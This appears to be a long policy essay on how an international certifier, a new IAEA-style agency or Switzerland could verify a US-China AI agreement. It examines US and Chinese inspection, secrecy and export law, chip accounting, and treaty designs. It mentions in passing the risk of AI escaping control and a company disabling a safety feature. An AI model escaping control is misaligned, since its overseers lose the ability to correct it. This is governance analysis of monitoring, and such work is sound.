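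A certifier working under contract can continue only as long as both governments allow it. In August 2026, according to a Shenzhen trade office's weekly bulletin, the Chinese bodies that run compulsory product certification stopped hiring US-based certifiers for follow-up factory checks. An invitation is the quickest way to arrange access and the easiest to cancel. Even when nuclear-armed states admit the IAEA under voluntary-offer agreements, they choose which sites to open to inspection.

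### How America admitted chemical weapons inspectors

The United States has already opened private factories to international inspectors. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the next year Congress passed a law setting the terms for OPCW inspections of American sites. Those terms are now in the U.S. Code under the title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

The State Department, which the Act designates as the US National Authority, must authorize every inspection. For a routine inspection, it must notify the owner within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. An FBI agent accompanies the team on almost every visit. The president can object to any individual inspector, and no court can review the objection.

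The owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", as the U.S. Code puts it. The government must then go to a judge, and what it has to prove depends on the type of inspection:

- For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant. The judge must issue one promptly if the government swears to a list of facts, including that the site falls under the Convention and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure. Nobody has to suspect the owner of anything.
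- For a challenge inspection, which a member state requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant. That requires probable cause, meaning evidence that makes a violation reasonably likely.

Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorized inspection breaks the law.

Under a similar law for AI, quarterly visits to a declared data centre would be routine. A visit to a suspected secret site would need evidence, and much of it might come from Chinese intelligence, which Beijing would probably not want to show to an American judge.

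The president can also refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Convention contains no such exception, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection. No country appears ever to have requested one, so the conflict is untested. In an AI agreement, such an exception would matter from the first day, because a president could plausibly call almost any inspection of a frontier laboratory a threat to national security. China would probably demand the same right. The agreement would then have to count a refusal as "we could not tell".

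Several smaller limits would also cause trouble if Congress copied them into an AI law:

- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory. For AI, the sample might be a copy of a model, so the jointly guarded neutral data centre that the Oxford team proposed could examine American models only if it stood on American soil.
- Inspections may not extend to research data unless the Convention requires it. Training logs are research data, so an AI treaty would have to name them.
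- For most types of chemical plant, a judge can issue a routine warrant only if the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. The test certificate needs four a year. If the owner kept refusing, the third would fail.
- Each warrant must state the latest date on which the inspection will end, which does not suit cameras or network taps that stay in place.

Permanent monitoring would be a large step beyond the 1998 Act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to AI chips. It concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

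The 1998 Act also provides for managed access through "facility agreements", which an AI law could copy almost unchanged. The National Authority negotiates an agreement for a site, listing the areas, computers, records and data that inspectors may and may not see. The owner can take part in preparing for the negotiations.

### Who pays if a secret leaks?

A company cannot easily sue an inspector who has immunity, so Congress let it sue the US government instead. FAS's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* reproduces the full Act, which requires the company to give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the company then presents enough initial evidence that an inspector took or revealed its secrets, the government has to disprove the claim.

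The government can try to recover the money from the inspector's home country if that country directed the theft. It must also impose sanctions for at least ten years on the people responsible, and for at least five years on a country that the president finds knowingly helped them, subject to certain conditions.

Compensation has a constitutional basis too. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property that the government must pay for if it takes it. Congress might hesitate to cover the theft of a frontier model's weights, which could cost billions of dollars, compared with perhaps millions for a stolen chemical process.

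### Searches, classified information and exports

The Act provides for warrants because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business without the owner's consent, but that a neutral inspection plan could justify one without any suspicion of a violation. Courts allow inspections without warrants in a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing. Whether AI could become one of them is an open question.

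The government could try to avoid the problem by making consent to inspection a condition of federal contracts, which many AI companies want. The 1998 Act prevents this for chemical inspections by barring the government from requiring anyone to give up a constitutional right in return for a contract or other benefit. Congress would have to decide whether to give AI companies the same protection.

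Classification would be a smaller obstacle at a commercial site than at a military one. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. That usually excludes a company's ordinary training logs but may include a model built for the Pentagon. Foreigners cannot normally get a security clearance, so the president or an authorized official would have to approve any release of classified information to them.

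Nuclear weapons design is a special case because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret. A dangerous-capability test could draw such information out of a commercial model, which is another reason to limit the test's output to "pass" or "fail".

US export law applies even to disclosures made inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign visitor, the Commerce Department treats this as an export to the visitor's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Letting the visitor look at equipment also counts if it reveals the technology. The rule uses the visitor's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so a Swiss inspector and a Chinese inspector on the same team could need different permissions. Published information is exempt, and so are foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

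The rule's scope has changed with the administration. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same limit as in the test certificate. That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them, though it has since restricted foreign access to particular models.

The Commerce Department can write exemptions. One already covers items that the IAEA and the OPCW need for their inspections, and a new certifier could ask for the same treatment. An information barrier would also help, because an inspector who learns only "true" or "false" has received no technology, so there may be nothing to license.

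### Chinese data and secrecy law

Chinese law has no equivalent of an owner's right to require the government to get a warrant for an international inspection. The main obstacles are rules about who may receive information, and several authorities decide on exceptions.

The Data Security Law of 2021 sorts data by its importance to the state. In the English text, DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), "core" data concerns national security and the lifelines of the economy, while ministries and regions draw up catalogues of "important" data. Three provisions bear directly on a certifier:

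- Article 31 controls the sending of important data abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the security assessments.
- Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. This article has featured in the long dispute over American audits of Chinese companies. An international certifier is arguably neither kind of body, but a cautious company would ask first. The article also tells officials to handle such requests under any treaty that China has joined, so a treaty could settle the matter.
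- Article 24 allows a national security review of any data handling that may affect national security, and the decision is final.

Article 35 obliges organisations to cooperate when the police or state security services lawfully seek data, so a certifier without immunity might have to hand over any files it kept in China.

The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, is harder to plan around because its scope is uncertain. Article 13 (National People's Congress, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024) covers "secrets concerning science and technology" if a leak could harm national security or interests. The national secrecy administration defines the details, and the Central Military Commission does so for military matters. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that the law's ambiguity leaves the government discretion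 over whom to prosecute.

Chinese law allows foreigners to receive state secrets, but it has become vaguer about who can approve this. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the 2010 version gave the decision to the responsible departments of the central or provincial government, while Article 37 of the new version refers only to "relevant state provisions". Under the State Council's 2024 implementing regulation, the organisation that holds the secret must carry out a review and sign a confidentiality agreement with the foreign recipient. Taking secret material out of China requires official approval, and top-secret material may not leave unless the state makes a special rule. Opening a site that is itself a state secret also requires approval.

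The regulation could delay an inspection even if nobody refused it. If an organisation that handles secrets thinks something unlisted should be secret, it must protect that information at once and report it within ten working days. The secrecy authorities then have ten working days to decide. An inspector's question could therefore go unanswered for four weeks of a thirteen-week quarter.

A foreign certifier probably also could not install its own network tap on a Chinese computer system that holds state secrets. Such a system must pass an official security test before use, and companies that build or maintain one must normally employ only Chinese citizens for the secret work. The certifier would need either a special rule or a licensed Chinese contractor, and Washington would not trust the contractor.

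The Counter-Espionage Law is the greatest personal risk for inspectors. Since its 2023 revision, espionage has included obtaining "documents, data, materials or items" that concern national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. The law has no procedure for licensing a foreigner to collect such material. To be safe, an inspector would need either immunity or a way to show that the access was lawful. People who gather business information also face this danger. In March 2023, before the revision took effect, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained its five local employees.

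A certifier could not rely on foreign law to escape these laws. According to a later issue of the Shenzhen bulletin, China's justice ministry declared in August 2026 that parts of an EU investigation of the retailer JD.com improperly applied EU jurisdiction abroad.

### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with permission or not at all. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and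 Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

China's proposed export restrictions, short of a ban, could apply to models with at least two trillion parameters or certain leading capabilities, according to China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026). That would include some of the models a certifier would most want to examine. Public comment closed on 15 November. Some transfers have had to be registered in advance since the day the proposal was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

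The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A certifier could therefore send test questions to a model in China without exporting the model. Copying its weights to a neutral data centre in another country would probably need a licence. For models in the banned category, the ministries would have to change the list or write an exception.

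Inspection inside China may not avoid the controls either. The July 2025 notice from the commerce and science ministries puts listed technologies with both civilian and military uses under export control rules as well. China's Export Control Law covers giving controlled items to foreigners, much as the American deemed-export rule does. The lists also affect data law, because a recommended Chinese standard treats data about listed technologies as "important data", according to CISTEC (2024), a Japanese centre that studies trade controls. Once the draft is final, the same training record could need clearance from both the commerce ministry and the Cyberspace Administration.

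### Every permission for one certificate

Suppose an international certifier wants to use inspectors from several countries to issue the test certificate for two commercial data centres, one in Texas and one in Guizhou. These are the permissions it would need, some of them only if the site or its data is sensitive.

| Step | Texas | Guizhou |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agreement | Senate approval or an Act of Congress, and a statute on entry | Ratification by the Standing Committee |
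| Admit the team | Visas, an order or statute granting immunities, and no presidential objection to an inspector | Visas, immunities in the agreement, and acceptance by the security services |
| Enter the site | National Authority's authorization, then the owner's consent or a warrant | A government order to the owner, and separate approval if the site is a state secret |
| Read logs and code, and interview engineers | Commerce Department licence or exemption for each nationality, and official release of anything classified | Secrecy review and confidentiality agreement, and a commerce ministry licence for controlled technology |
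| Install measuring devices | Facility agreement or new statutory power | Owner's agreement, and security testing if the system holds secrets |
| Run the agreed tests | Energy Department clearance if the answers could reveal nuclear weapons design | Secrecy clearance if the tests touch military or other protected information |
| Send evidence and the finding abroad | Export licence for any controlled technical detail, and a rule on copies of models | Data security assessment, export licence, and approval to remove any secret |
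| Act on "false" | Statute allowing the government to halt the run | Order from the responsible ministry |

In the United States, one statute could grant most of these permissions, and the president could direct officials to grant most of the rest. No single ministry in China could grant them all, so the central Party bodies that oversee national security and secrecy would have to instruct the ministries to do so. A certifier would be wise to ask for that instruction in writing before sending staff to China.

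The chemical precedent suggests how long this takes. The Senate approved the Convention in April 1997, Congress passed the Act in October 1998, and inspectors first entered private American plants in 2000. A certifier could start counting chips at a commercial site sooner, if invited, because the count reveals little information that either country controls.

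## Could a new agency modelled on the IAEA do it?

A new international agency would come closest to solving the legal problem, because its founding treaty could include the right of entry, the immunities and the duty to act on a finding. Supporters of such an agency usually name the IAEA as the model. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among them. In May 2026, OpenAI called for a global body that would include China.

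### How the IAEA works

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Its statute, which came into force in 1957, tells it to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to keep the nuclear material under its watch out of military programmes. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how it is governed:

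- The General Conference consists of all the member states, 178 of them in 2024.
- The Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with a balance between regions.
- The Director General runs the agency and its inspectors. A candidate needs two-thirds of the Board and the approval of the General Conference.

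Inspectors can enter an IAEA member country only after it signs a separate safeguards agreement, which sets out what it must declare and where they may go. The inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the IAEA, can impose sanctions or authorise force.

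An AI agency could copy nearly all of this, including the rule that forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes copying the double mandate too, so that the agency would share the benefits of AI as well as inspect it. That would give poorer countries a reason to join. A certifier for the United States and China doesn't need a double mandate, and an agency that also promoted AI would have an interest in finding that AI programs were in order.

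### Inspectors whom both powers already admit

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Some of these states, including West Germany and Japan, complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. In response, President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian sites to inspection too. The other nuclear powers recognised by the treaty later made similar offers, and all of these offers led to voluntary-offer agreements.

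| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1980 | 1989 |
| What it offered | A long list of civilian sites, from which the IAEA chooses | Civilian sites that China designates, from which the IAEA chooses |
| What it kept out | Any site with direct significance for national security | All military sites, and any civilian site it leaves off the list |
| Sites the IAEA has inspected | A plutonium store at Savannah River, South Carolina, among others | A Russian-supplied uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi and a research reactor at Tsinghua University, among others |

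Both states can take sites off their lists and withdraw material from inspection. The IAEA allows for this in its yearly conclusion, reporting that the material at the chosen sites either stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn as the agreements permit. The agency inspects only a few of the sites on offer because it learns more by spending its money in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

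The two governments could make the same kind of offer for AI fairly quickly. Each would list commercial data centres, and the agency would pick some of them. The test certificate would suit this arrangement well because it covers a single data centre. But each government would leave the sites that worry the other off its list.

The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is a better precedent because its treaty gives no state a special status. It inspects chemical plants in both the United States and China. Its staff monitored the destruction of the American chemical arsenal, which ended in July 2023, and in China they monitor the destruction of shells that the Japanese army abandoned in the Second World War. So both governments know how to host foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. However, they had already decided to give up chemical weapons, and neither wants to give up frontier AI.

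### Nuclear accounting for chips

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. It considers how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want to use it, and whether it could start within a year. The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with outside material such as news and tips from other governments, so a state that lies has to make its lies agree with records it does not control.

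Krawec examines three of the tools closely:

- An open-source database has high feasibility. The IAEA's version gathers news, journal articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reporting has medium feasibility. Companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, and could add summaries of how much computing they use.
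- A confidential, itemised list of all the hardware in a data centre has low feasibility, because no central body exists that could demand it.

For the test certificate, the order of usefulness of these tools is roughly reversed. A certifier could hardly begin without the hardware list, and news reports cannot show what a chip computed. Krawec's low rating reflects current conditions, and founding an agency would remove the main reason for it.

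The IAEA feeds such lists into a calculation called a material balance. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains at the end. Any result other than zero is material unaccounted for. The same calculation works for chips. If a data centre began the quarter with 100,000 chips, received 20,000 and shipped out 5,000, inspectors should find 115,000. If they find 112,000, 3,000 are missing.

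The IAEA judges a loss of nuclear material against the amount needed to make a bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. For the test certificate, the comparable amount is about 32,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in three months. Three thousand missing chips would take more than two and a half years to finish the same run. But if eleven sites each lost 3,000, a secret data centre could use them to finish it in three months, so the new agency would have to add up small losses across the whole country.

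The method does not work for computing itself. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, and an inspector may yet find it, but an hour of computing leaves only records behind. An inspector who arrives at the end of the quarter can discover that chips are missing but not that computation is unaccounted for. The agency would therefore need instruments that run continuously. The IAEA has experience of this too. Scher and colleagues quote figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

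### A treaty that the two powers run

Scher and colleagues offer the most detailed design. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the test certificate, and require approval for any run above 10^22. Within 120 days, any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared site. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

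An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Under it, a technical body with its own Director General would track chips and monitor their use. A run between the two limits would go like this:

1. The developer's government reports the planned run in advance, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the operations.
2. The technical body's staff examine the code and data under supervision. They may not take copies away.
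3. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, approve the run in writing. Either can refuse.
4. The technical body monitors the run and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

The Director General can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it goes.

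Each government would also monitor the other with its own satellites and intelligence agencies, and would promise not to obstruct the other's monitoring. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it collected, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues believe that Washington and Beijing will insist on drawing their own conclusions. They are probably right, but the technical body would then be collecting and sharing records more than certifying anything. The design also fails the espionage criterion, because foreign inspectors would see complete training code and both governments would receive much more than an agreed answer.

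The vetoes are a more serious problem. A challenge inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's approval, and the Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, no single state can block a challenge inspection. Either country could also block a formal finding that it had broken the AI treaty.

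Taiwan is another difficulty for any agency that tracks chips, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites there under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agency could use the same kind of agreement if Beijing consented.

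### An agency without China

Belfield would build the agency gradually out of existing cooperation between American allies. Government institutes would first test the newest models, then share their methods and data. Governments would turn the methods into common standards at AI summits. The agency would then check remotely whether companies were following the standards, and would try out inspections of data centres only at the end. These inspections could be limited to opening randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring, which carries much less risk of espionage than reading training code.

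Members would have access to advanced chips, and states that refused inspection would not. Belfield argues that this would be easier to enforce than nuclear export control. Each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies.

Belfield sees an advantage in including every country that develops frontier AI, since none could then undercut the others on safety, but expects China to stay out. The reasons are the general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and Western fear of Chinese spying. An agency of American allies might do useful work, but it could not certify the two countries' AI programs to each other, because China would have no reason to admit it or to believe its reports on American laboratories.

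In principle, the offer of chips might change China's mind. The threat to withhold them has little effect, because Washington already restricts what China can buy. To offer chips as a reward, the United States would have to relax those controls, which Bessent kept out of the September proposal.

### Sensors first, inspectors second

A group at Uppsala University starts from a database of 33 arms control treaties. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a new organisation with three layers:

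- A global monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with whatever companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member state asked.
- Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, with no government having to accuse another.

The automatic trigger is the best idea in any of the three designs. States rarely accuse a great power or its friends, and with the trigger they would not have to. It would also bypass the veto in the Scher draft. But the alarm has to be accurate. If the network watched 100 data centres in one country and each set off one false alarm a year, the agency would carry out 100 needless inspections a year in that country, five times the maximum of 20 in the Scher draft. Estimates of computing from power use are too rough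 today to support a trigger that both governments would respect.

The monitoring network has a precedent in the organisation that detects nuclear explosions for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its planned network has 337 facilities. The treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States and China signed it in 1996 but have not ratified it. Most of the stations operate anyway, including some in those two countries, but on-site inspections cannot begin until it does. An AI agency might well get stuck at the same stage, with working sensors but no right to enter a building. It could then report that a site used a surprising amount of electricity, but it could not sign the test certificate.

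### Votes, vetoes and money

A new agency is more likely to meet the legal authority criterion than the other three, provided its treaty resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention and not a voluntary offer agreement. Whether countries see the agency as neutral depends largely on who votes in it.

No state has a veto on the IAEA's Board. On 12 June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The United States voted in favour and China against. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed them later that month. Israel had its own reasons and did not need the Board's permission, but a government deciding whether to let a majority of foreign states judge its AI program would remember that the attacks came soon after the Board's finding.

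Either power could lose a vote that matters greatly to its security under majority voting, or suppress a finding if it had a veto. Keeping the board out of findings would avoid both problems. The board could choose the Director General, approve the budget and set the procedures, while the inspectors sent each certificate to both governments at the same time. None of the three designs does quite this, but they don't rule it out.

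Governments can also block an agency's work by withholding money. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and in 1982 it suspended its participation for several months after the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. Under the Scher draft, the Council's members would fund the whole agency, so at first either of two governments could leave it without enough money to operate. If members paid several years in advance, the risk would be smaller.

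Trump's opposition to global regulation is a reason to keep the agency small, with two customers and a narrow task.

### Who would do the inspecting?

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, roughly 4 to 38 times as much. Arms control agencies have usually hired from fields with few private-sector alternatives, but AI companies would want to hire most people who could spot a falsified training log.

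The two governments could close this gap if they wanted to. A hundred inspectors at AI salaries would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, compared with about $10 million at inspectors' current pay. That is a lot for an international agency but little compared with the billions that companies spend on a single large data centre. The main obstacle is the UN pay scale, which a new agency would not have to adopt. Many of the staff could be paid less than AI salaries, since counting chips and checking seals does not require a top engineer. Good pay would also make inspectors harder to bribe.

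Keeping staff is also hard. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the rule for a loss of expertise. An AI agency might want more turnover than the OPCW, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly. But an inspector who expects to leave will think about the next job, perhaps at the company under inspection. The agency could pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a year or two.

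The two governments care more about the nationality of the agency's staff than about their salaries. If the agency excluded Americans and Chinese, it would lose most of the world's frontier AI experts. If it hired them, each government would suspect the other's citizens. China could point out that in the 1990s American intelligence used the UN commission that was disarming Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, as American newspapers revealed in 1999. The United States could cite the case of Meng Hongwei, a Chinese official whom China detained on a visit home in 2018, while he was president of the police organisation Interpol.

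A state can normally refuse individual IAEA inspectors, a right it can also abuse. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment experts. An AI agreement could limit each side to a few refusals a year. Americans and Chinese could design the procedures and train inspectors from other countries, who would do the work that exposes secrets.

A new agency would have no record of guarding against espionage. It would need protection from its first day, as the Russian operation against the OPCW in The Hague showed. But it could build its systems around information barriers from the start, while an older organisation would have to adapt its existing systems.

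### What Iran and Syria show

Wasil accepts that inspectorates supply valuable facts but doubts how much action those facts lead to. The IAEA can only refer a violation to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia prevented harsher measures. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and the OPCW did not open an official investigation. Agreements also depend on domestic politics, as the American exit from the Iran deal showed.

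These cases are weaker evidence against a certifier, whose job ends once it has reported its finding to both governments. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, so neither could expect the Council's help against the other. If one of them cheated, the other would respond by dropping its own limits, which would not require a vote. The certifier would provide early and credible notice of the cheating. Wasil also argues that even a temporary AI agreement could be worth having if it gave researchers 10 or 30 years to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

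Another of Wasil's doubts is harder to answer. Governments founded the IAEA after they had seen the danger at Hiroshima, while experts still dispute when and how AI could cause a catastrophe. Belfield replies that testing models will produce the evidence, whatever it turns out to be. That is reasonable, but it means agreement on the tests has to come before the agency.

The record also suggests that inspectors are better at confirming violations than at discovering them. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then investigated. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which no inspectorate monitored. An AI agency would need a way to receive and act on tips.

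Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, likes the idea of an IAEA for AI but thinks the attack on Iran shows its limits. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he observes that Iran was bombed even though almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings about the country. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, which the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about.

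Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects it in AI. An agency might track the ten largest data centres quite easily, but tracking the top hundred would be much harder. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because the feature slowed its research.

The agency might also have less time to act than nuclear inspectors do. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react if it broke the deal. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI could be months, but might be hours or seconds. The quarterly test certificate would already be too slow in some cases. A site with 100,000 chips could start a prohibited run on the first day of the quarter and finish it in 29 days, two months before the certificate was due. The agency would have to report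 suspicious activity as it happened and use the certificate only as a final record of the quarter.

Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI systems could eventually do some of the auditing, faster than any human inspector could. But somebody would have to build the auditing system, and both governments would have to trust it. The more persuasive defence of the agency is that it does not need to catch everything. Neither government wants AI to escape control or to help terrorists make biological weapons, and if each knew that the other was taking basic precautions, both would have less reason to compromise on safety.

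A deeper objection is that the powers might never agree to anything worth certifying. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. This objection applies directly to a ban like the one in the Scher draft, but less to the test certificate, which lets a developer train a model of any size once the tests are done.

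### How long it would take

The IAEA opened about three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech, and its inspections developed slowly. The early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from the early 1970s. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and it came into force in April 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put one cycle of AI progress at 6 to 24 months, so between two and seven generations of models could pass in the time it took to set up the IAEA.

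AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside the companies to read their messages, work logs and code, instead of waiting for a new agency. That would be quick, but it would remove the neutral third party and most of the secrecy.

A less drastic shortcut would be to copy how the OPCW started. Its preparatory commission began work in The Hague in 1993, soon after governments signed the convention, and recruited and trained inspectors while countries ratified it. The first inspections followed within weeks of the treaty taking effect. Washington and Beijing could set up a similar commission by executive agreement and let it practise on a few listed data centres, under terms like those of the voluntary-offer agreements. Its first certificates would cover only what each government chose to show, but it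 would have trained inspectors ready if a treaty ever gave them the right to see more.

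## Could Switzerland do it?

A new agency would take years to set up, so the two governments might prefer a country they already deal with. Switzerland is the obvious candidate. It has stayed out of foreign wars since 1815, and in 2024 Geneva hosted the first official US-China meeting on AI.

A neutral state could play three different roles:

- **Hosting talks.** The state provides rooms, security and discreet diplomats, and has no say in the result.
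- **Hosting a laboratory.** The state provides a protected building in which scientists test models or check records for a certifier. The jointly guarded data centre that the Oxford team proposed would need a host like this.
- **Issuing certificates.** The state's own officials inspect data centres in both countries and sign the findings in its name.

Switzerland's good record as a host of talks is weak evidence of how either government would receive a Swiss certificate. A biased host could do little damage, but a biased certifier could hide or invent a violation.

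### What neutrality requires

The European powers recognised Swiss neutrality as permanent in 1815, after the defeat of Napoleon. The Hague Conventions of 1907 set out a neutral state's duties towards countries at war. It may not fight, supply troops or let either side use its territory, and any limits it puts on private arms exports must apply to both sides equally. A permanently neutral state also has to stay out of military alliances in peacetime. (Singapore's neutrality, by contrast, is a policy with no treaty behind it.)

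These rules do not cover economic sanctions, which each Swiss government decides on as a matter of policy. According to the Swiss Federal Council's page *Neutrality Initiative*, Switzerland largely adopted the European Union's sanctions after Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022. Switzerland had not broken the law of neutrality, but that August Russia refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral.

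Some Swiss politicians tried to prevent a repeat with a "neutrality initiative", which would have amended the constitution to bar Switzerland from imposing non-UN sanctions on countries at war, and from cooperating with a military alliance unless Switzerland faced attack. On 27 September 2026, 70.1% of voters and every canton rejected it, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that the country remained neutral and would continue to decide on sanctions case by case.

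Beijing's main concern is whether Switzerland would join Western sanctions on China in a war over Taiwan. The initiative would have guaranteed that it stayed out. Without that guarantee, a Swiss government could join the sanctions within days, giving China a reason to expel Swiss inspectors just when both sides most needed reliable information. So far Switzerland has been cautious about China, and it did not adopt the EU's 2021 sanctions over Xinjiang. Chinese state media did not treat the vote as a betrayal. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) quoted Cassis and the Swiss newspapers without criticism.

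### The inspectors in Korea

Switzerland has helped verify an agreement between an American-led side and a Chinese-backed one once before. The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the Korean War and barred both sides from bringing in reinforcements. During the negotiations, the American-led UN Command demanded that each side inspect the other without restriction. The northern side fiercely opposed this and in December 1951 suggested neutral inspectors who would visit only agreed ports (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023, *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*).

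The UN Command agreed and nominated Sweden, Norway and Switzerland. The northern side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command would not accept the Soviet Union as neutral, so each side dropped one nominee, and the other four countries formed the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. Poland and Czechoslovakia were Soviet allies, but they qualified because the armistice counted a nation as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea. The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, also worried about Switzerland's position and told the cabinet in 1952 that the Swiss would be "the neutrals of a belligerent party".

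The text of the armistice, which the US-China Institute at USC in Los Angeles has published, gave the inspectors a narrow task:

- Each side could replace its soldiers one for one, with up to 35,000 arrivals a month, and could replace worn-out weapons with others of the same type.
- Soldiers and weapons had to pass through ten ports of entry, five in each half of Korea, with an inspection team at each. Ten mobile teams could investigate reported violations elsewhere.
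- Every team had at least four officers, half of them from Sweden and Switzerland and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia.
- The inspectors could check that no extra weapons arrived but could not examine secret designs, an early form of managed access.
- The commission reported to a joint body of the two armies, which passed the reports to both commanders.

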